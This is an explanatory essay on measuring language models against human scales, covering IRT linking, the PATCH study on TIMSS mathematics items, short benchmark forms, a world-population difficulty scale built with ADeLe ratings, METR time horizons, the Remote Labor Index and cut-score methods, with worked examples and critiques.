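Linking means relating scores from different tests or groups. Equating is its strictest form, in which scores from two tests become interchangeable, as NCBE intends for bar exams taken on different dates. Both tests must measure the same construct with equal reliability, and the conversion between their scores should be the same whichever group of test takers analysts use to calculate it. Human tests often fail to meet these requirements. Odermatt, Schweizer and Grob expect most intelligence tests to fail the same-construct requirement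 when researchers compare overall IQs.

Linking a model to a human scale uses the IRT formula in reverse. Suppose three items have a discrimination of 1 and difficulties of −1, 0 and 1 among adults, whose abilities have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. A model gets the two easier items right and the hardest one wrong. For a test taker of ability θ, the probability of this pattern is

L(θ) = P₁(θ) × P₂(θ) × (1 − P₃(θ))

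The maximum likelihood estimate is the θ that makes L as large as possible. Here it is about 0.8, which is the 79th percentile of adults if abilities are normally distributed. With three items, the standard error is about 1.3, so the estimate is almost useless. With 88 items of the same mix, the standard error would fall to about 0.24.

The calculation assumes that the item parameters estimated from people also hold for the model. If the hardest item were only as hard for models as the middle one, the same three answers would imply an ability of about 0.4, the 66th percentile. If such differential item functioning favours models on most items, the human scale overstates every model's ability.

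The pattern of a model's answers can partly show whether the human scale fits it. If the model had missed the easiest item and solved the other two, its estimate would still be 0.8, because the three items have equal discrimination. But a person of that ability is about seven times as likely to miss only the hardest item as to miss only the easiest. A model that often fails easy items while solving hard ones doesn't fit the human scale well, even though the formula still gives it an ability estimate. For related evidence, *Do LLMs Give Psychometrically Plausible Responses* (2025) compares the probabilities that models assign to answers on items from NAEP, an American school assessment, with the responses of human test takers.

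### PATCH: four models and 56 school populations

Fang, Oberski and Nguyen (2025), in *PATCH! Psychometrics-AssisTed BenCHmarking of Large Language Models against Human Populations*, set out a procedure for comparisons of this kind:

1. Define the construct, the model and the human population.
2. Find a test that its developers have validated on that population, or write one.
3. Turn the items into prompts and collect the model's answers.
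4. Fit IRT models to the answers of a representative human sample.
5. Estimate the proficiency of the people and the model on the same scale, with a margin of error.

Few existing tests are suitable, because the population has to be clear, the items have to be public, and researchers need either the human answers or the item parameters. Fang and colleagues know of only two academic tests that meet these conditions without a formal agreement with the publisher, and only for certain years. They are TIMSS, an international assessment of mathematics and science, and PIRLS, a reading test for children aged nine and ten.

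They chose the 2011 TIMSS mathematics test for eighth-graders, who are about 13 or 14. In each of 56 countries and regions, TIMSS typically tested a random sample of about 4,000 students from about 150 schools. The 88 released items cover number, algebra, geometry, and data and chance. In one of the easier items, students find the missing number in 4/14 = □/21.

More than a third of the items contain visual elements, so the researchers chose four models that could process images: OpenAI's GPT-4V, Google's Gemini-Pro-Vision, and Alibaba's Qwen-VL-Plus and Qwen-VL-Max. They scored the models' answers by hand under the official TIMSS rules. For the 48 multiple-choice items, they used the three-parameter formula:

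P = c + (1 − c) / (1 + exp(−1.7 × a × (θ − b)))

Here c is the chance that a test taker with very low proficiency picks the right answer, and 1.7 is a constant that keeps a on its traditional scale. If c is 0.25, a student whose proficiency equals the item's difficulty has a 62.5% chance of answering correctly, not 50%. For 30 of the open questions, c is zero. The other ten open questions allow partial credit, and a related formula gives separate probabilities for wrong, partly right and right answers. All the item parameters came from the TIMSS database.

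To allow for sensitivity to prompts, the researchers tested each model with 11 versions of the instructions. The versions differed in small ways, such as the capitalisation of a heading or the order of bullet points. This gave 11 proficiency estimates per model, which the researchers combined by inverse-variance weighting:

θ = Σ(θⱼ / vⱼ) / Σ(1 / vⱼ)

Here θⱼ is the estimate from version j and vⱼ is its variance. More precise estimates get more weight. For example, an estimate with a standard error of 0.2 gets four times the weight of one with a standard error of 0.4.

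GPT-4V came first on both raw accuracy and IRT proficiency, but some other positions changed:

| Test taker | Rank by share correct | Rank by IRT |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4V | 1 | 1 |
| South Korea | 2 | 2 |
| Chinese Taipei | 3 | 4 |
| Singapore | 4 | 3 |
| Russian Federation | 7 | 9 |
| Qwen-VL-Max | 8 | 7 |
| Gemini-Pro-Vision | 9 | 8 |
| Hungary | 12 | 17 |

These ranks come from the paper's chart. Its text places Gemini-Pro-Vision and Hungary one rank higher, probably because those figures date from the 2024 version, *PATCH! Psychometrics-AssisTed benCHmarking of Large Language Models*, which didn't include the Qwen models.

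The more important change was that GPT-4V's lead over South Korea was statistically significant on raw accuracy (t = 3.19, p < 0.01) but not on the IRT scale (t = 1.25, p = 0.24). A researcher who looked only at accuracy could have concluded that GPT-4V had beaten the average student of every participating country and region. Fang and colleagues write that the IRT result rejects superhuman performance. That claim is too strong, since a non-significant difference means only that the data don't establish a lead. The comparison is also with a national average, so if GPT-4V exactly matched that average, about half of South Korean eighth-graders would still outscore it.

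The margins of error for the models are probably too small. The t-tests had about 10 degrees of freedom, which suggests that the analysis treated the 11 prompt versions as independent observations. All the versions used the same 88 questions with slightly different formatting, so we can infer little from the margins about how a model would do on other questions or with substantially different instructions. Fang and colleagues also count the models' narrower intervals under IRT as a gain in precision, but the two charts use different units, so we can't tell from the width of the bars whether precision improved.

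Fang and colleagues think the models are unlikely to have seen the items in training, because the items are under copyright and hard to extract from the original PDF, and the models didn't recognise the items' identification numbers. This last check is weak, because a model could have learned an item's text without its number. The argument is even weaker for newer models, because the researchers have released the items in a format that models can read.

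The four models are also several generations old. A current model might well answer all 88 items correctly, in which case L(θ) would keep rising with θ and the model's proficiency would have no finite estimate. To measure it, researchers would need harder items with response data from people. Fang and colleagues have released TIMSS items in advanced mathematics and physics from the final year of secondary school, which might be hard enough until models improve further.

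PATCH gives models a defined human reference population, but it assumes that the students' item parameters also apply to models. Fang and colleagues acknowledge that it is debatable whether a test validated only on people is valid for models, since the two may solve problems differently, but they still prefer such a test to an unvalidated benchmark. Their preference is reasonable for a claim about how well a model does on eighth-grade mathematics questions, but a claim about its general mathematical proficiency needs evidence that the parameters hold for models.

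### Benchmarks short enough for people

A researcher could also start with a benchmark written for models and shorten it enough to give to people. The 8,500 questions in GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, would take a person more than 140 hours at a minute per question. Gignac and Ilić (2025), in *Psychometrically derived 60-question benchmarks*, point out that human intelligence tests typically have only 15 to 60 items. They used the results of 591 models to shorten GSM8K and two tests of common sense, HellaSwag and WinoGrande, to about 60 questions each.

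The items within each short form were highly consistent with one another, with a coefficient omega (a measure of internal consistency, like Cronbach's alpha) between 0.96 and 0.99. Scores on the short forms correlated at about 0.90 with scores on the full benchmarks. Even with a correlation this high, a model that is exactly average on a short form would typically score anywhere within 0.44 standard deviations of the average on the full benchmark, or between the 33rd and 67th percentiles of the models. Random error alone can't easily explain this spread when omega is so high, so the selected questions may measure something slightly different from the full set.

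Gignac and Ilić propose comparing models directly with people as one use of the short forms. This would need a human sample from a defined population, and the short forms might work less well in that sample than among models. If nearly everyone answers a common-sense question correctly, it can't show how people differ, even if it separates weak models from strong ones well. Reliability also depends on how much test takers vary. If omega is 0.96 among models and people's abilities have half the standard deviation of models', then with the same random error, omega among people would be about 0.86.

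The same caution applies to metabench. Kipnis, Voudouris and colleagues (2024) built it by selecting the most informative of 28,632 questions from six benchmarks, using the results of more than 5,000 models. Short forms like these make human testing affordable, but researchers would have to re-estimate the item parameters from people's answers before placing a model on a human scale.

### Calibrating questions to the whole world

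TIMSS can only compare a model with students of the ages and countries it tested. *From Human-Level AI Tales to AI Leveling Human Scales*, a paper from February 2026 by Peter Romero and colleagues, aims to compare models with everyone alive. The method has five stages: collecting questions that people have answered, rating what each question demands, estimating the share of the world's population that would answer it correctly, converting that share into a level, and checking the estimates on samples with known results.

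The questions came from five sources. All are text-only, since the researchers excluded any that relied on pictures.

| Source | People tested | Questions used |
|---|---|---|
| PISA, a school assessment | 15-year-olds in 57 countries | 64 |
| TIMSS | Students in grades 4 and 8 | 300 |
| ICAR, a public set of reasoning tests | Two samples of about 97,000 and 145,000 people with average ages of 26 and 25, and two small samples | 25 |
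| UK Biobank, a health study | 168,415 people in a British cohort recruited at ages 40–69 | 13 |
| ReliabilityBench, a benchmark for models | 189 residents of the US and UK | 401 |

The largest samples are far from representative of the world's population. About three quarters of the people in the first ICAR sample lived in the United States, and most were students. ReliabilityBench supplies about half of all the questions but the fewest people.

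To rate the questions, the researchers used ADeLe (Annotated Demand Levels), 18 scales for what a task demands of a test taker. The scales cover abilities such as attention, comprehension and quantitative reasoning, several kinds of knowledge, and features of the task such as how unusual it is. A question can demand a lot of reasoning and very little attention. According to the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence's *ADeLe v1.0*, the original battery has ratings for 16,108 questions from 20 benchmarks. Microsoft's *ADeLe* describes how researchers compare a model's results with these ratings to profile its strengths and weaknesses and predict its performance on new tasks.

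Each scale runs from 0 to 5 or more, and written rules define the levels. For most of the knowledge scales, *Tracking AI progress across 18 cognitive dimensions* defines level 1 as what people typically learn in elementary school, level 2 in middle school, level 3 in high school, level 4 in an undergraduate degree, and level 5 in graduate study or beyond. A language model rates each question by these rules, and people have checked a subset of its ratings.

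ADeLe levels are criterion-referenced, meaning they describe the task but not how many people can do it. Romero and colleagues want each level to also correspond to the proportion of humanity that can do the task.

### Estimating a success rate for humanity

Survey researchers usually correct an unrepresentative sample by post-stratification. They calculate a result for each demographic group and weight each result by the group's share of the population. Suppose 20% of the world's people have a given level of education, and 40% of that group can answer a question, compared with 10% of everyone else. The world success rate is then 0.2 × 40% + 0.8 × 10% = 16%.

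This works only if somebody has tested each group. If the sample includes only the more educated group, the 10% is missing. Romero and colleagues ask a language model to make the whole adjustment instead. They give it a description of the people tested, the question and its answer, and how many of them got it right. The model then estimates what percentage of the world's population would succeed under similar exam conditions.

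In one example from PISA, students had to use the formula n/P = 140, where n is a man's steps per minute and P is the length of his pace in metres, to work out the walking speed of someone with a pace of 0.80 metres. The answer is about 5.4 km/h, and 19% of students succeeded. The researchers prompted five language models (GPT-5 Chat, GPT-4.1, Llama 4, DeepSeek v3.1 and Grok 3) to estimate the success rate for a randomly chosen person in 2025, after allowing for factors such as differences between countries, age, health, access to education and forgetting. They used 27 wordings of each prompt.

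They then converted success rates into levels on a logarithmic scale. With a base B of 10, each additional level means that a tenth as many people succeed. But the paper uses two formulas:

L = −log_B(p)

L = log_B(√B / p)

Here p is the share of the world's population that succeeds. For a question that 2% of people can answer, the formula without √B gives −log₁₀(0.02) = 1.7, and the formula with √B gives log₁₀(3.16 / 0.02) = 2.2. The second result is always half a level higher, because √B adds 0.5.

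The version without √B fits the paper's description of the scale, in which levels from 1 to 2 are "uncommon" (1–10% of people succeed) and levels from 2 to 3 are "rare" (0.1–1%). It also assigns level 0 to a question that everyone can answer, while the version with √B assigns it 0.5. If a level of 2.2 was calculated with √B, a reader who used the version without it would conclude that one person in 158 can answer the question, when the correct figure is one in 50. The paper should specify one formula for reporting levels. The choice doesn't affect comparisons between questions, since it moves them all by the same amount.

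Moderate errors have little effect on a logarithmic scale. If 5% of the less educated group in the earlier example could answer the question, instead of 10%, the world rate would be 12% instead of 16%, and the level would rise by only about 0.12. Errors that change the rate severalfold matter more.

### How well the extrapolation works

Nobody has tested a representative sample of humanity, so the researchers checked the method on samples with known results. They gave a language model the success rate of a subgroup, such as younger participants or students from one country, and asked it to estimate the rate for the full sample. They also measured how close the subgroup's unadjusted rate was to the full-sample rate.

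| Test | Mean error, adjusted | Mean error, unadjusted | Correlation, adjusted | Correlation, unadjusted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ICAR | 0.03–0.04 | 0.068 | 0.92–0.98 | 0.95 |
| TIMSS | 0.12–0.16 | 0.129 | 0.53–0.71 | 0.83 |

The errors are shares of people, so 0.03 is three percentage points. The ranges cover the five language models.

On ICAR, the adjustment removed between a third and a little over half of the error. It also ranked the questions more accurately, with rank correlations of 0.91 to 0.97 for the five models, compared with 0.89 for the unadjusted rates. The ordinary correlations in the table, which measure how close the relationship between the estimated and true rates is to a straight line, rose for three models and fell for the other two. The task was also fairly easy, because each subgroup remained part of the full sample. If women make up half a sample and have a success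 rate of 60%, and men have a rate of 50%, the full-sample rate is 55%, which is only five points from the women's rate before any adjustment.

On TIMSS, the adjustment mostly made the results worse. Every model ranked the questions less accurately than the unadjusted country rates did, with a best correlation of 0.71 compared with 0.83, and only two had a slightly smaller average error. The comparison is approximate because the adjusted and unadjusted figures may not cover the same countries, but the gap in correlation is hard to dismiss. TIMSS is also the more relevant test for a world scale, because its subgroups are countries. On PISA, the models had correlations of 0.76 to 0.83 and errors of about 0.09 to 0.11.

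Romero and colleagues found two clusters among the countries in TIMSS. In one, which included the United States, England, Australia, New Zealand and Ireland, estimates correlated with the true rates at about 0.59. In the other, which included Singapore, South Korea, Finland, Egypt, Morocco and Indonesia, the correlation was about 0.02, so the estimates were almost useless for telling which questions were harder. The researchers argue that the method's failures are therefore predictable rather than random, because it works where a country resembles the models' training data and fails with cultural distance.

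That explanation is plausible, but it makes the problem worse for this purpose, because averaging over more prompts and models would reduce random errors but not a shared bias. The five English-speaking countries named in the better cluster have about a twentieth of the world's population.

These checks also can't validate the final step, extrapolating from a known sample to the whole world, and the language models disagree widely about it. The paper compares their world estimates with a set of reference values, apparently the success rates in the original samples. For TIMSS, DeepSeek v3.1's estimates differ from the reference values by 9 percentage points on average and the other four models' by 43 to 45 points, so DeepSeek's estimates must differ from each of the others' by at least 34 points on average. If one model estimates that 50% of humanity would answer a question correctly and another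 estimates 16%, the question's level is 0.3 or 0.8, depending on which model the researchers trust.

The paper treats DeepSeek's smaller difference as better accuracy. But if the reference values are the original success rates, a small difference only means that DeepSeek changed them less. TIMSS tests schoolchildren who have recently studied the material, so a large adjustment for the whole population could be correct.

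### Why level 4 means different things on different scales

ADeLe's original rule of thumb was that success becomes ten times rarer with each level on every scale. Romero and colleagues tested this by comparing the rated levels with their estimates of world success. For each scale, they kept only the questions whose demand was at least as high on that scale as on any other. They averaged the estimated difficulty at each level from 1 to 5 and fitted a straight line through the averages. A slope of m gives a fitted base of 10 to the power of m, so a slope of 1 matches the assumed base of 10.

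| Scale | Fitted base | How many times rarer success is two levels up | R² |
|---|---|---|---|
| Volume | 32 | about 1,000 | 0.65 |
| Attention | 17 | about 300 | 0.86 |
| Knowledge | 5 | about 26 | 0.77 |
| Comprehension | 1.6 | about 2.6 | 0.43 |

Volume reflects how long a fully competent person would need to read and complete the task. The paper's text gives the base for comprehension as about 1, but its results table gives 1.60. With a base of exactly 1, success would be equally common at every level, while with a base of 1.6 it is about 6.6 times rarer at level 5 than at level 1.

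If these bases are right, the original levels can't be compared across scales. Suppose a model improves from level 2 to level 4 in both knowledge and comprehension. In knowledge, this means moving from high-school-entry material to undergraduate material, which 26 times fewer people can handle, while in comprehension the level 4 tasks are ones that only 2.6 times fewer people can handle. A profile showing equal progress on both would be misleading as a comparison with people. Romero and colleagues recommend applying the fitted bases before comparing scales, and suggest moving some levels and writing harder comprehension tasks for the top of the scale. They conclude that current models are further ahead of people in knowledge than on other dimensions.

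The fitted bases are too uncertain to support precise conversions. Each line is fitted to at most five averages, and with five points R² must exceed about 0.77 to be statistically significant at the 5% level. Attention passes this threshold, knowledge is borderline, and volume and comprehension fall short. On the scale for understanding other people's minds, the line slopes the wrong way, so higher levels appear easier. The researchers attribute this to having few examples at levels 3 and 4. The paper also explains the steep line for volume partly by what is hard for a transformer, the type of neural network behind language models, even though the success rates are supposed to describe people.

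### Is humanity a unit like the metre?

Romero and colleagues argue that researchers can use language models to calibrate a scale for language models without circularity, just as people could define a unit of length as the average human foot and then use it to measure feet and anything else. The world's population only defines the unit, and, as with the metre and the degree Celsius, the choice of unit matters less than applying it consistently. Once the scale exists, researchers can place any group, such as educated 15-year-olds, or any particular model on it.

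A good defence of the choice of population is that its exact makeup matters little as long as everyone uses the same one. The first metre was meant to be a fraction of the distance from the North Pole to the equator and was slightly too short, but that did no harm to anyone who used the same metre. Similarly, including babies in the world's population makes "human level" easier for a model to reach, but this matters little. If a tenth of the population can't attempt any of the questions, every level rises by about 0.05, so comparisons between questions don't change.

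The defence doesn't cover errors that vary from question to question, which, unlike an incorrect metre, distort some measurements more than others. If language models overestimate how many people can answer American history questions and underestimate how many can answer questions about Indonesian customs, the scale puts the questions in the wrong order. Errors that differ across the 18 scales would also undermine the comparison between knowledge and comprehension, and allowing that comparison is a main reason for using a common population.

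Saying that a question is at level 2 also implies that about one person in 100 can answer it, whereas a length in metres implies nothing about the Earth. Policymakers who read that a model exceeds 99% of humanity will take this as a finding about people. Romero and colleagues acknowledge that the language models they used have Western and English-speaking biases, and that the resulting scale may treat particular cultural or educational norms as universal.

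Researchers could keep the scale from changing with the choice of language model by publishing a permanent list of questions and levels. This would make results repeatable, but the levels would keep any errors in the original estimates. Correcting those errors requires human data. Researchers could translate a few dozen of the questions and give them to random samples of adults in countries such as Indonesia, Egypt and Morocco, where the method currently performs worst, to measure how far off the estimates are.

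## Judging scores without a reference population

A company that wants a language model to handle its software bugs needs to know how many of them the model can fix, and may not care how the model ranks among people or other models. A criterion-referenced score is meant for such cases because it describes what the test taker can do. Katz and colleagues used one when they compared GPT-4's bar exam result with the states' pass marks.

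### A domain, representative items and a cut score

The criterion in a criterion-referenced score is a domain of tasks, although people often think it means the pass mark. "Adding two single-digit numbers" is a usable domain, but "mathematics" is too vague because it doesn't specify how much of a test should be algebra.

The items also have to represent the domain. Suppose a developer draws 200 tasks at random from a domain and a model completes 160 of them. The developer can estimate that the model can do 80% of the tasks in the domain, with a 95% confidence interval from about 74% to 86%. This estimate doesn't use any other test taker's score, but it requires the developer to define a population of tasks instead of a population of people.

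Few benchmarks have a reference population. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) point out in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* that benchmark builders often choose tasks because current models fail them, as they did for HellaSwag and Humanity's Last Exam. A score of 40% on such a benchmark doesn't mean that a model can answer 40% of any natural class of questions.

A yes-or-no decision also needs a cut score, and someone has to justify it. The best-known method is named after William Angoff, whose work on norms came up at the start. Each judge imagines a candidate just competent enough to pass and estimates the probability that this candidate would answer each item correctly. The sum of a judge's probabilities is the score that judge expects from the candidate, and the cut score is the average of these sums across all the judges.

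Here is how three judges might rate the 60-question test from the first section, if it had 20 easy, 20 medium and 20 hard items:

| Judge | Each easy item | Each medium item | Each hard item | Expected score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.90 | 0.65 | 0.40 | 39 |
| B | 0.95 | 0.70 | 0.45 | 42 |
| C | 0.95 | 0.75 | 0.55 | 45 |

The cut score is 42, so a test taker with 42 correct answers just passes, regardless of the average for adults (36) or engineering students (48). Without judge A, though, the cut score would be 43.5 and the same test taker would fail. Having only three judges gives the cut score a standard error of about 1.7 points. With 15 judges who disagreed as much as these, it would be about 0.8.

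The judges' estimates describe a person, so they may not fit a model. Their borderline candidate gets 18 or 19 of the easy items right. A model could also reach 42 by getting 12 easy, 14 medium and 16 hard items right, a pattern the judges never considered. If the easy items cover basic safety rules, that pass means very little. A separate minimum for the easy items would solve this problem, but only if the judges thought of it in advance.

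### METR's time horizon

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, measures a model's ability by its 50% time horizon, which is the time skilled people need to complete tasks that the model has a 50% chance of completing. ADeLe's levels also describe tasks by what they demand, but they are based on written rules, whereas METR mostly times people doing the tasks.

Kwa and colleagues started with 170 tasks, nearly all in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. The shortest take a person only seconds. Picking out which of four files is a shell script, for example, takes about three. One of the eight-hour tasks is to make a program for testing trading strategies run 30 times faster. The researchers timed people on most of the tasks and labelled each with the geometric mean of the successful attempts. For 21 tasks they had to estimate the time themselves. Each model then tried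 each task about eight times, and the researchers fitted a logistic curve to its successes and failures:

P = 1 / (1 + exp(−β(log h − log t)))

P is the chance that the model succeeds, t is the human time for the task, h is the model's 50% horizon, and β is how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. The equation has the same form as the two-parameter IRT formula, with log h as ability and log t as difficulty. In ordinary IRT, analysts estimate difficulty from the test takers' answers, but METR takes it from the human times.

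If β is 1, the formula simplifies to P = h / (h + t). A model with a two-hour horizon then has an 80% chance on a 30-minute task, 50% on a two-hour task and 20% on an eight-hour task. Its 80% horizon is 30 minutes, a quarter of its 50% horizon. Kwa and colleagues found 80% horizons four to six times shorter than 50% horizons. A user who can't easily check a model's work should look at the 80% figure, or a stricter one if METR had enough tasks to measure it.

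A two-hour horizon refers to tasks that take people two hours. Models are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. The 50% success rate that defines the horizon is an average across tasks, and a model's chance of success on a particular two-hour task can be much higher or lower. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. Among tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, it always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

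The method also assumes that every tenfold increase in human time makes a task harder for models by the same amount. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) dropped that assumption and re-estimated the horizons of 26 AI systems on 228 tasks. Difficulty for AI hardly changed as human time rose from two minutes to 30, but increased fairly steadily outside that range. Going from a three-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore a much smaller improvement than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold.

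### Whose hours they are

METR timed professionals with about five years' relevant experience on average, most of whom had attended one of the world's top 100 universities. They were skilled but new to each task, and METR compares them to new hires or freelance contractors.

People work much faster on code they know. When Kwa and colleagues had people fix issues in METR's own code, contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the staff who maintained it. At that rate, a fix that takes a contractor two hours would take a maintainer between 7 and 24 minutes. The models' results on these issues were in line with what the contractors' times would predict, but worse than the maintainers' times would predict. A model's two-hour horizon is therefore a reasonable guide for someone deciding whether to hire a freelancer, but a poor one for someone considering replacing an experienced employee.

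If slower people take k times as long on every task, every time label and every model's horizon is multiplied by k, and the horizons' doubling time stays the same. The doubling time does change if the slower group is slower mainly on some tasks. On SWE-bench Verified, annotators estimated how long each task would take an engineer already familiar with the code. Their estimates fell furthest below contractors' times on the easiest tasks. This made weak models look weaker and probably helps explain why horizons doubled in about 70 days on SWE-bench Verified, compared with 143 days for models from the same year on METR's tasks.

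The unit also depends on whether people can use AI. *WeirdML Time Horizons* defines its reference person as a median AI researcher working without AI, and uses a language model's estimates of how long that person would take. METR let people use AI on some of its longest tasks, which should make those people faster and the models' horizons shorter.

Individuals vary a lot too. In an analysis of its modelling choices, METR (2026) estimated that 80% of single human attempts fall within a factor of about three of a task's true length. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, found that a systematic error as large as the spread between people would make horizons 2.3 times longer or shorter. METR's labels also leave out failed attempts, and only 286 of the 558 attempts on the longer tasks succeeded. Including the failures raised horizons by 28–47%. The doubling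 time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis, so METR's trend is much better established than any one model's horizon.

### The November 2026 results

By early 2026 the best models were completing most of METR's tasks, and estimates of their horizons had become very imprecise. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives Claude Opus 4.6 a horizon of about 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. Leaving out the publicly available tasks cut the estimate to about seven hours. In May METR warned that its task suite couldn't reliably measure horizons above 16 hours.

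METR then added longer, harder tasks with checkable answers. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, report horizons of up to 27 hours for public models on these tasks. The best horizon in March 2025 was about an hour, so it doubled nearly five times in 20 months, or about once every 4.2 months. Kinniment and colleagues put the current rate at one doubling every 3.6 months. If the old ratio between the two horizons still holds, a model with a 27-hour horizon has an 80% horizon of roughly five to seven hours.

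Models usually match or beat the skilled people METR tested on coding and optimisation tasks. They are weaker on tasks that are hard to score, though they are improving. METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff judged none of the evaluations useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

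So the 27 hours apply to self-contained tasks with checkable answers. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares METR-style estimates with data on how OpenAI and Google use models internally. At 80% success, the METR-style horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times as long as Google's. Naam inferred the METR-style horizons from the Epoch Capabilities Index instead of measuring them on METR's tasks, so the exact ratios deserve little trust. I would still expect a gap like this, because METR describes its tasks as much "cleaner" than real work. The gap is a reason not to apply the 27 hours to other kinds of work, but I don't think it makes the figure wrong for self-contained tasks with checkable answers.

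### The Remote Labor Index

*Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika and colleagues, October 2025) uses paid work as its domain. It gave AI agents real freelance projects and counted how often the result was judged at least as good as a human professional's. The best agent met that standard on 2.5% of projects. *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (Anthropic, November 2026) reports scores on the index of 41.3% for Claude Fable 5.2 and about 21% for both Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra.

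The 41.3% is a share of projects. It doesn't mean that Fable 5.2 outperforms 41.3% of freelancers or could take over 41.3% of freelance work. The second claim would require the projects to represent the market, and even then a share of projects can differ greatly from a share of labour. If nine projects take two hours each and the tenth takes 82, a model that succeeds on only the nine short ones has completed 90% of the projects but 18% of the work.

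A human-level score would be below 100%. If a second group of equally good professionals did the same projects, each would do better than the original freelancer about as often as worse. If graders saw no difference on a fifth of the projects, the second group would be "at least as good" on 60%, which would put 41.3% closer to parity than it looks. The second group's true score could be lower, because the comparison products come from paid work and may be better than a typical freelancer's work. Without such a group, nobody knows what score a competent person would get.

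### The norms behind the criterion

Both measures depend on human performance, even though they don't rank the model. Angoff remarked in 1974 that norms lie behind criteria, and Hoover had similar doubts about criterion-referenced scores. For example, seven of METR's original tasks have a continuous score, and a model "succeeds" if it reaches the average score of people who worked for seven to nine hours. A stronger human sample would raise that threshold, and a model could go from success to failure without changing its answer. In the Remote Labor Index, the norm sample for each project is one freelancer.

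Still, judging scores without a reference population avoids several problems with norms. A 27-hour horizon stays at 27 hours when a competitor releases a better model, whereas a percentile among models would fall. Adding forty near-copies of a weak model doesn't change the horizon either. METR doesn't need a census of language models, or enough people to locate the 99th percentile. Progress also stays visible, whereas the rise from 2.5% to 41.3% would be hidden if every agent were reported only by its rank among current agents.

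However, the unit can go out of date. If METR timed people again with today's AI tools, many tasks would take them less time, and every model's horizon would shrink. A horizon given in hours should therefore include the date of the timings and the tools people were allowed to use, much as a norm table should include the year of its sample.

The choice of tasks matters about as much as the choice of people. When METR (2026) moved to a larger task suite in January, the measured time horizon rose by 55% for GPT-5 and fell by 57% for one version of GPT-4, though neither model had changed. But the doubling time stayed at about 196 days.

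Scores still depend on how the model is set up. METR tests each model on a small set of development tasks, then chooses the software that gives the model tools and manages its steps. It also checks whether the model had a large enough budget of text to work with. The resulting time horizon applies to the model with that setup, just as a questionnaire score applies to the model with a particular prompt.

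A company can get further from norms by testing a model on its own work. It could draw 200 of last year's bugs at random, run the model in the configuration it plans to use, and count how many fixes pass its tests. The cut score can come from costs. If each success saves an amount s and each failure costs c, using the model pays when its success rate is above

c / (s + c)

When a failure costs four times what a success saves, the model has to succeed more than 80% of the time to save money overall. The company can set this cutoff without asking judges to imagine a borderline candidate or timing a freelancer. The cutoff still reflects the price of human work, because s, the amount a success saves, depends on what the company would otherwise have paid someone to fix the bug.
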